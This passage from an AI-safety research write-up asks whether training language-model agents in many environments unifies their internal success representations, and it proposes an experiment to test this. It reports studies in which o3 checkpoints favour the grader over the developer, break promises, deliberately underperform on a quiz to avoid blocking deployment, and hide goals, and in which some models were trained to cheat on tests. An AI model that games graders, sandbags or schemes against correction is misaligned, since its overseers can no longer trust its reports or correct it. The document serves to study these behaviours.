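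Changing only the belief about the grader isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style and starts to use it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. The documents therefore also give an opposing authority the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ while the developer $D$ prefers the alternative, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

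$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, and the logit of a rate $R$ is $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The team used three harmless features of Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. Covering three features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference took 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other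 two.

They also tried a feature with higher stakes. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needs that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

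In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint was also far more sensitive than the early one in a second test about falsifying regulatory reports.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The method also detected a difference in models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one feature, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

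This is good evidence that a late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about its grader affect its choices, at least in short coding tasks. The team examined several other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, and found none that adequately accounted for it. The result doesn't connect reward-seeking with environment diversity, because the checkpoints differ in how far training had progressed and the team did not experimentally vary the number of environments. The study also measures behaviour, so it doesn't show whether o3 represents the grader's approval along one direction.

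### The same motive in a new setting

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs. A model might try to please its user in a chat and its grader in a coding task. The fourth claim in the argument, that the agent would pursue the same thing elsewhere, therefore needs separate evidence.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests how much o3's behaviour depends on the wording of a prompt. The prompt asks for one kind of number, and a hint suggests a different kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. The same was true when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when following it would increase a "cost" or "loss". The late checkpoint also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. The model was therefore probably responding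 to the meaning of reward rather than to a particular word, though these tests are all variants of a single environment.

A rival account predicts that training in many environments will produce different motives in different contexts. According to *RL creates split personas*, a model trained in an environment that rewards cheating learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like that one. Other environments weaken or cancel the general lesson, but part of the specific lesson remains. If half of an agent's environments reward cheating and half punish it, the agent can learn where cheating is rewarded without becoming more inclined to cheat overall.

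In the *Physics of RL* model, every environment's effects on the others add up, so a useful general pattern keeps gaining strength. In the split-persona account, environments work against each other. Which happens in practice probably depends on whether the same motive earns reward in every environment. The split-persona account presents no new experiments and doesn't really explain why models write more about graders as training continues. It gives a probability of about 30% that "the grader would want this" is a convenient excuse for whatever earns reward.

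Similar behaviour in training can't show whether an agent pursues a single general goal. Geodesic models three runs that start with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking. Both ways of thinking earn the same reward, so the runs look identical during training, but they behave differently in a new setting. Whichever way of thinking was more common at the start becomes even more common relative to the other. The model has only one task, and Geodesic lists training on multiple tasks as an extension it would like to see.

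### Beyond the current task

An agent can want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something later, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to cover both. A success code is unlikely to distinguish the two motives either, because an agent with either one benefits from knowing whether its current attempt will score well.

The discussion under the toy-environment post shows how difficult this is with a real model. One reader argued that a schemer would probably not follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal its misalignment and invite developers to correct it. Another participant replied that a model might reasonably expect to get away with it, since such misbehaviour rarely leads to heavy retraining. The same participant doubted that this o3 checkpoint was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, given its limited abilities,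 but thought that nobody could currently tell which kind of reward-seeker it was.

A more useful test makes success on the current task conflict with something the agent might want later. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a quiz will block its deployment. The late capabilities checkpoint deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the finished o3 did so in 10.8%. The researchers think the consequences for deployment, or for the model's capabilities, were at least part of the motive. A shared success direction could help interpret this result. If its reading rose as the model gave wrong answers on purpose, the direction would be tracking something other than the quiz score.

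Scheming may not require thoughts about reward. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as necessary for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a different goal. One reader offered the counterexample of an AI that is meant to promote dumbbells but has learned to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It might behave as intended for now because doing so eventually leads to more dumbbells with arms. According to a reply, an AI could protect its goals from threats after training, such as a bad safety evaluation, without considering reward, but it would have to reason about the reward process to stop training from changing its goals.

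### Goals without a shared code, and a shared code without a goal

An agent with separate success codes can still pursue a single general goal. Suppose the three-job agent's goal is always to please its grader. At the start of each task, it writes a sentence about what the grader will probably check, then works towards that. It could recognise "exit near", "tests pass" and "right item in basket" with three perpendicular directions, because the written plan connects them to the same goal. A researcher who found those directions would be wrong to conclude that the agent had three narrow motives.

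Something like this may make o3's reasoning hard to capture with one direction. During training, o3 increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever was judging it. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered the model along a direction separating "evaluation" from "deployment", its actions became more aligned on some tests and less aligned on others. In some cases, steering either way removed the misaligned actions. They concluded that the model was probably not using this contrast as its concept.

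A hidden goal would be even harder to find this way. If an agent does well in the shop only to avoid retraining, directions fitted to the grader's scores will show whether it is succeeding at shopping. The agent could represent its progress towards avoiding retraining in a separate code that nobody has looked for.

The reverse is at least as plausible. Language models seem to have a weak common signal for "going well" before they train in many environments, and a patchwork of narrow motives could easily make use of it. Let the agent's activations in environment $e$ be

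$$h = h_0 + q_e(x)\,s$$

where $h_0$ is everything unrelated to success, $s$ is the shared success direction, $x$ is the current situation, and $q_e$ measures how well things are going by that environment's standards. In the maze, $q_e$ might be closeness to the exit, and in the shop, how well the basket matches the request. The direction is the same in both, and so is the mechanism that tells the agent to persist or turn back, but the agent has no goal that covers the two. Put it in an unfamiliar environment, and the shared direction supplies a scale for success without determining what should count as success there. The CoinRun agents had something similar on a smaller scale, a single estimate of success that was tied to the wall and not to the coin.

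Finding a unified success code should therefore make us only slightly more confident that an agent has a general goal. Suppose we think an agent is equally likely to have one general goal or a patchwork of narrow ones, and that a unified code would appear in 80% of agents with a general goal and 60% of patchwork agents. Finding one would raise the probability of a general goal from 50% to about 57%. These percentages are invented, but unified codes can't be very rare among patchwork agents if the shared signal comes mostly from the starting model.

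## What experiment would show whether diversity unifies success representations?

Researchers would train agents that differ only in the number of training environments, then measure how similar each agent's success directions are across environments. Nobody seems to have published a full plan for this experiment, though several people have proposed parts of one.

### Proposals in print

*Physics of RL* comes closest to such an experiment, with a four-stage sketch for testing its toy model in language models. Researchers would start with a model and a set of environments, including some where reasoning about reward earns more reward than local skill does. If there is no such gap, they could create one by fine-tuning the model or altering the environments. Next, they would fine-tune the model to reason about reward more often, because a very rare habit might never appear at a feasible scale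 of training. They would then train a copy in each environment separately to see whether larger gaps make reward-seeking take over faster and how much of it carries over to other environments. Finally, they would train copies in subsets of the environments and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting frequency in larger subsets.

The post recommends this over analysing existing training runs, where it describes studying the model's assumptions one by one as "hopelessly difficult". The sketched experiment examines what a model writes and does, but anyone who ran it could also save the activations. They would need an extra copy of the model that skips fine-tuning, since teaching a model to reason about reward could change its success representations before the experiment starts.

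Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, includes the question of whether reinforcement learning gives agents internal representations of goals. Nanda recommends understanding the finished agent first, then rerunning the same analysis on an intermediate checkpoint. The list doesn't include varying the number of environments.

In a comment on the summary of *How's it going?*, a reader proposed checking whether the maze vectors track a run's total reward as well as its final tile. Han didn't know, but expected the vectors to separate high-reward runs from low-reward ones and planned to try it. The same check would be useful in every environment an agent trains in. Højmark and colleagues also call for auditing checkpoints during training, though their aim is to look for reward-seeking.

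The 2020 CoinRun study, *Understanding RL Vision*, varied the number of training levels and examined the agents' internals, but it relied on few agents and on subjective ratings. A new experiment can avoid these problems by fixing the number of runs and the main measure in advance and scoring the results with a program.

The design below is new, but most of its parts come from published work.

### Nested sets and a fixed panel

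The 400 public environments that Zeng and colleagues built are a good starting point. Their comparison had only one set of each size, so a new study should use several of each. Researchers could shuffle the pool and take the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 environments as five nested sets. Doing this five times and training one agent on each set would give 25 agents.

Each shuffle needs its own random seed because the strategies an agent happens to try early can affect what it ends up learning, as Geodesic's toy model illustrates. Repeating one shuffle with several seeds would show how much of the variation comes from chance in training rather than from the choice of environments.

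All the agents get the same total training, for example 400 steps with 128 problems per step. Zeng and colleagues needed 2 to 8 days on eight GPUs for a run. At that rate, 25 agents would take roughly 10,000 to 38,000 GPU-hours.

The comparison should also use at least two base models. Across eighteen training runs on two base models, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems, but that these problems differed between base models. If success representations also depend on the base model, running more seeds of one model would make the result more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds for other models.

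Researchers then test every agent on the same sixteen environments. Twelve of them, and any close variants, are never used in training. The other four come first in the shuffle, so every agent trained in four or more environments has trained in them. If success directions become more similar among these four but not among the other twelve, that would suggest that training connects environments to a common signal one by one. If they become more similar among the twelve, that would mean the agent also represents success more uniformly in environments it has never seen.

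The problems in Zeng and colleagues' environments require a written answer, not a series of actions in which an agent could notice a mistake and turn back. A few of the twelve environments should therefore have many turns. ScienceWorld, a text-based world of science experiments, and AlfWorld, one of household chores, are good candidates. In both worlds, *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) used linear probes to read stepwise success from the activations of a fine-tuned Llama2-7B, including in situations unlike those the probes were fitted on.

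### When to save checkpoints

The important changes may come very early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same internal features across 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model learning mathematics. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity came in the first 50 steps. In *LegoEnv* (2026), a larger Qwen model trained in 1,516 environments. By step 40, its pass rate had risen from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, and it stayed in that range while its training reward kept rising. *LegoEnv* interprets this as the model continuing to fit its training environments after it had learned whatever transferred.

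Success directions could follow the same course, becoming more alike at first and then less alike as the agent learns the details of each environment. The final checkpoint alone would not show the early rise, but checkpoints at steps 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 400 should. By step 40, an agent with 256 environments has seen an average of only 20 problems from each, so a rise by then could hardly come from mastering the individual environments.

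### Extracting the success directions

To avoid confusing success with easy tasks, researchers should build each direction from successful and failed runs of the same task. This limits which tasks they can use. If an agent solves a task with probability $q$, the chance that $r$ attempts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$$

according to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. With sixteen attempts, this is almost 100% when $q$ is 0.5, but 56% when $q$ is 0.95 and 15% when $q$ is 0.99.

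As agents improve, their easiest tasks drop out of the data, so two agents' success directions could differ just because they come from different tasks. The best solution is probably to collect a library of successful and failed runs in advance, from the starting model and a few trained agents, and feed the same runs to every checkpoint. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using the same 400 examples and prompt template for both. It also stresses matching examples for length before interpreting any difference in the activations.

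An agent might represent its own progress differently from the progress it reads about in someone else's run, so researchers should repeat the measurement at a few checkpoints with runs the agent produced itself.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Du and colleagues' model earned its reward only if it gave the right answer inside a particular pair of tags. Training raised the share of answers with the tags from 9% to 53%, while the share of correct answers, ignoring format, changed much less. If researchers label runs by reward in such a case, their success direction may mostly track whether the model used the tags. If every environment requires the same tags, the directions from different environments would agree almost perfectly just because the format is shared. Researchers can avoid this by labeling runs by whether the answer is right and comparing only runs that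 used the tags.

The directions will be noisier in some agents than in others, which makes them look less alike than they are. Splitting each environment's runs into two halves, with different tasks in each, gives a correction:

$$U_{AB} = \frac{\cos(v_A, v_B)}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

Here $\rho_A$ is the cosine between the two directions fitted on the halves of environment $A$'s data, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are each fitted on half of their environment's data. If the maze and shop directions have a cosine of 0.3 and both values of $\rho$ are 0.6, the corrected cosine is 0.5. The correction becomes unstable when $\rho$ is close to zero. An environment with such a weak signal in some agents should be left out for all of them, so that every agent has the same panel.

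Researchers should choose which layer to analyze before seeing any trained agent, and report results from other layers too. In Du and colleagues' model, the largest change in any feature was over four times as big at layer 27 as at layer 6, so an analysis of early layers alone could miss most of what training changed.

The experiment also needs steering, because cosine similarities between success directions can't show whether the agent uses them. At the first and last checkpoints, researchers would add each environment's success direction to the activations in the other environments and record how often the agent changes its approach. As in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, they would also add random directions of the same length for comparison.

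### Less practice in each environment

With total training fixed, an agent with 256 environments trains far less in each one than an agent with four. If training gradually makes each success direction more specific to its environment, the 256-environment agent's success directions would look more unified only because it had trained less in each environment.

As a control, researchers compare agents at equal performance as well as at equal training. For each of the four panel environments that the agents trained in, they find the checkpoints at which different agents have the same success rate on a fixed set of problems. The set must be fixed because Zeng and colleagues' environments get harder as the agent improves. After 400 steps, their models had reached difficulty levels ranging from 0 to 12, so a 90% success rate in training could reflect problems of very different difficulty.

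Comparing agents at equal performance also has a problem, because the agent with more environments will usually need more training steps to catch up, which gives its activations more time to drift. Lack of practice could explain a rise in unification that appears only at equal training, and extra training could explain one that appears only at equal performance. A rise in both comparisons would be much harder to explain in these ways.

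### More environments or more varied ones?

A set of 16 environments contains 120 pairs and a set of 256 contains 32,640, so the larger set is much more likely to include near-copies of any given environment. Agents trained on more environments might then have similar success directions only because they saw many near-copies.

The fixed panel removes part of this problem, because researchers measure the same 120 pairs of panel environments in every agent. But a held-out environment may still resemble something in the largest training set. To test whether this matters, researchers can change how varied the training environments are while keeping their number fixed. For example, they can train some agents on sixteen list-sorting puzzles and others on sixteen environments with as little in common as possible.

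*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) offers a way to choose the environments. It recorded a model's attempts in a pool of 200 environments, labelled the abilities each environment required, and used these profiles to select a spread-out subset. A subset chosen using one model also seemed to work for a model from another family. But the labels describe abilities, and two environments that require the same abilities can give quite different signs of success. It would be worth choosing a second subset by how the environments show progress, such as through error messages, points or silence.

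If sixteen varied environments unify an agent as much as 256 random ones, variety is doing most of the work.

### What the model already had, and what drifts anyway

Han and colleagues' results suggest that language models already have something like a general success signal before any of this training. Every comparison should therefore measure the change since step 0, using the same panel and the same library of runs.

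Even that change may have nothing to do with success. If training squeezed all the activations into fewer dimensions, almost any two directions would become more alike. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning kept changing which features mattered most throughout training, so researchers should expect a fair amount of change that isn't specific to success.

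Researchers can test whether the change is specific to success by fitting other directions in the same way. In each panel environment, one direction might separate runs in English from the same runs in French, and another might separate text with numbers from text without them. If these become more alike across environments as fast as the success directions do, the change isn't specific to success. Some of the comparison directions should concern layout, such as the start of a new reasoning step, because the features that grew most in Du and colleagues' model marked elements such as step breaks, arithmetic operators and the edges of mathematical formulas. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics, so other agents' representations may change differently.

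### Is reward necessary?

Agents trained in more environments also read more varied text, which could change their success directions even if reward had no effect. A control group can train in the same environments with rewards shuffled among attempts at the same problem. These agents would see the same kinds of problems and receive the same mix of rewards, but the rewards would no longer depend on success.

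Training with shuffled reward still changes a model. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which even spurious rewards improved accuracy by drawing out what a model had learned in pretraining. So if unification also rises with the number of environments under shuffled reward, the rise doesn't require feedback about success, but training could still have strengthened a signal the model already had.

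Another group of models should learn by supervised fine-tuning on successful runs from the same sets of environments. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, maze training had much the same effects with supervised fine-tuning as with reinforcement learning, so this group's success representations might become just as unified. The experiment should compare the groups throughout training, because in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* the most important features stayed much the same across the supervised checkpoints but changed gradually under reinforcement learning.

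### With and without a value head

GRPO has no value head, so testing whether one helps requires a second algorithm, such as PPO, which trains a critic to predict reward. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) shows that PPO is practical for training a language model in several environments at once. It trained Qwen3.5-4B in four environments, with the same number of episodes in each, and success on the training tasks rose in all four over 200 updates.

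The value head has to take the agent's own activations as input, not those of a separate critic network. One group of agents would use a single head for all environments, and another would use a separate head for each. If success representations become more unified only in the first group as environments are added, the shared head is probably responsible. Comparing the two groups is more informative than comparing either one with agents trained using GRPO, because PPO and GRPO differ in other ways too.

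The four extra groups (shuffled reward, supervised fine-tuning and the two kinds of value head) need only two of the five set sizes. Training each group on 4 and 64 environments, with three shuffles per size, would show whether the effect of adding environments changes. This would require 24 more agents.

### The statistical comparison

Let $D_{r,N}(t)$ be the main result for the agent that trained on $N$ environments from shuffle $r$, measured at step $t$. It is the rise since step 0 in the average corrected cosine between success directions, minus the same rise for the comparison directions. All agents with the same starting model have $D = 0$ at step 0, so the number of environments can only affect how $D$ changes from there. A simple model is

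$$D_{r,N}(t) = \left(\beta + \gamma \log_4 N + a_r + b_{r,N}\right) g(t) + \varepsilon_{r,N}(t)$$

with

$$g(t) = \frac{\log(1+t)}{\log 401}$$

The function $g$ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at step 400, mostly in the early steps. $\beta$ is the expected change for an agent with one environment, and $\gamma$, the main focus of the experiment, is the extra change each time the number of environments quadruples. The terms $a_r$ and $b_{r,N}$ allow for differences between shuffles and between individual training runs, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement error.

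Measuring 120 pairs of environments at nine checkpoints in 25 agents gives 27,000 cosines, but they are far from independent. All the cosines from one agent depend on the same training run, so one lucky run can shift them all. The units of replication are the five shuffles, each with its own seed. A good check on the full model is to fit a straight line relating the final $D$ to $\log_4 N$ for each shuffle and see how much the five slopes vary.

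With five shuffles, the experiment can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.02, an invented but plausible figure. The 95% confidence interval for their average would then extend about 0.025 either way, or 0.10 over the range from 1 to 256 environments. Ten shuffles would reduce that 0.10 to about 0.06. If the true rise were 0.05, both versions would probably fail to detect it. Researchers who find no clear rise should therefore report the range of effects they can rule out instead of concluding that diversity makes no difference.

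Two of the model's assumptions could easily be wrong. The first is that every quadrupling of the set size has the same effect. This would hide a threshold, so researchers should also estimate the effect of each set size separately. The second is that agents vary equally at every set size, but Park found that networks trained on several tasks differed less from seed to seed than networks trained on one. Letting the variance depend on $N$ would account for this.

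### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher skips the fixed panel and measures each agent on the environments it trained in. The first four environments are deliberately very different, and the larger sets add environments that fall between them. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Training environments | Average cosine after training | Average cosine in the starting model, same environments | Change |
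|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.10 | +0.12 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.17 | +0.12 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.26 | +0.11 |
| 256 | 0.42 | 0.30 | +0.12 |

After training, the average cosine is almost twice as high with 256 environments as with four. This isn't strong evidence that diversity unifies success representations, because the starting model shows the same trend. It already represented the environments in the larger sets more similarly, and training added about 0.12 to the average cosine regardless of the number of environments.

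That 0.12 might not be specific to success either. If the comparison directions became more alike by 0.10 over the same training, subtracting that change would leave only about 0.02.

Using the fixed panel and a common library of runs would have prevented the false trend, because the starting model's average would be the same for every agent. Subtracting that average would still be useful for showing how much of the final similarity was already present in the starting model.

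### Trying it on small networks first

Two published testbeds could reveal flaws in the method for much less money. Neither uses a pretrained language model, so they test whether diversity can produce a shared representation of success from scratch.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* trains small networks to steer hidden machines. In one task, a number grows by one binary digit at a time, and the network wins if the final number is divisible by three. The network chooses about half of the digits, and the rest are random. With one digit left, the network has a 75% chance of winning under the best play if the number is a multiple of three or one more than a multiple of three. If the number is two more than a multiple of three, the network cannot win, because neither digit would make the final number divisible by three.

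Researchers can compute the true chance of success this way for every moment of every machine, so they don't have to infer it from wins and losses. The published networks, with about 63,000 parameters, each learned one machine. A small-scale version of the main experiment would train a single network on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 machines and fit a direction to the true chance of success in each.

The machines need to be chosen carefully, though. In another of the tasks, the network wins if the digits contain an even number of ones. The chance of winning stays at 75% until the last digit, whatever has happened so far, so a success representation has nothing to track. The networks also often fail to learn the hidden state of machines in which no digit leads two different states to the same next state. A probe failed to recover the hidden state in 86 of 103 such cases.

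Banyan, the grid world from Seth and colleagues, is better for comparing kinds of variety, and its code is public. They ran ten seeds for each PPO comparison in their experiments with a single switch between sets of tasks, so a reasonable number of repeats is feasible. A new study would only have to save the activations and compare success directions between families of recipes. However, all of Banyan's tasks share one set of rules, which makes them narrow variants of one environment, so we could infer little about mazes and shops from a null result there.

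### What each result would favour

The explanations for unification predict different curves as the number of environments grows.

| Result, after subtracting the starting model and general drift | Explanation it favours | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise with every quadrupling | Reuse becomes more valuable as practice in each environment gets scarcer | The rise should be smaller when agents get more practice in each environment |
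| Little change, then a sudden jump | A general habit overtakes local skills once there are enough environments, as in *Physics of RL* | Making the habit more common beforehand should bring the jump forward |
| Rise up to 4 or 16 environments, then a plateau | A few hidden variables are enough to describe success, and a few environments reveal them all | Varied sets should reach the plateau with fewer environments than narrow ones |
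| Separate clusters of similar directions | Environments share a code when their feedback or useful reactions are alike | Giving two clusters the same kind of feedback should bring them together |
| Same rise for every number of environments | Training connects each environment to a signal the starting model already had | The rise should appear even in agents with one environment |
| No rise for any number | Training leaves the model's success directions roughly as they were | Steering may still show a change in how agents use them |
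| Decline | Agents recognise the environment and keep separate solutions, or training is too thin to connect them all | Only separate solutions should survive a comparison at equal performance |

A threshold would be the most interesting result for *Physics of RL*, but a jump in the cosines wouldn't confirm the toy model, which is about how often an agent reasons about reward. Researchers would also need to check whether behaviour changed at the same point. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this with relatively little fine-tuning. Using one harmless coding preference and one rival authority, it would take two fine-tuned copies of each agent, or 50 for the main experiment. If adding environments increased unification but not the agents' sensitivity to the grader's preferences, a general habit such as checking one's work would explain the result better than reward-seeking.

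An average can hide the clusters, so researchers should also report the participation ratio and the full matrix of cosines for the panel.

The cosine similarities and the steering results might also disagree. If the success directions are as similar in agents trained on four environments as in agents trained on 256, but steering with the maze's success direction changes behaviour in the shop only in the agents trained on 256, diversity has probably taught agents to use a signal that was already present with four environments.
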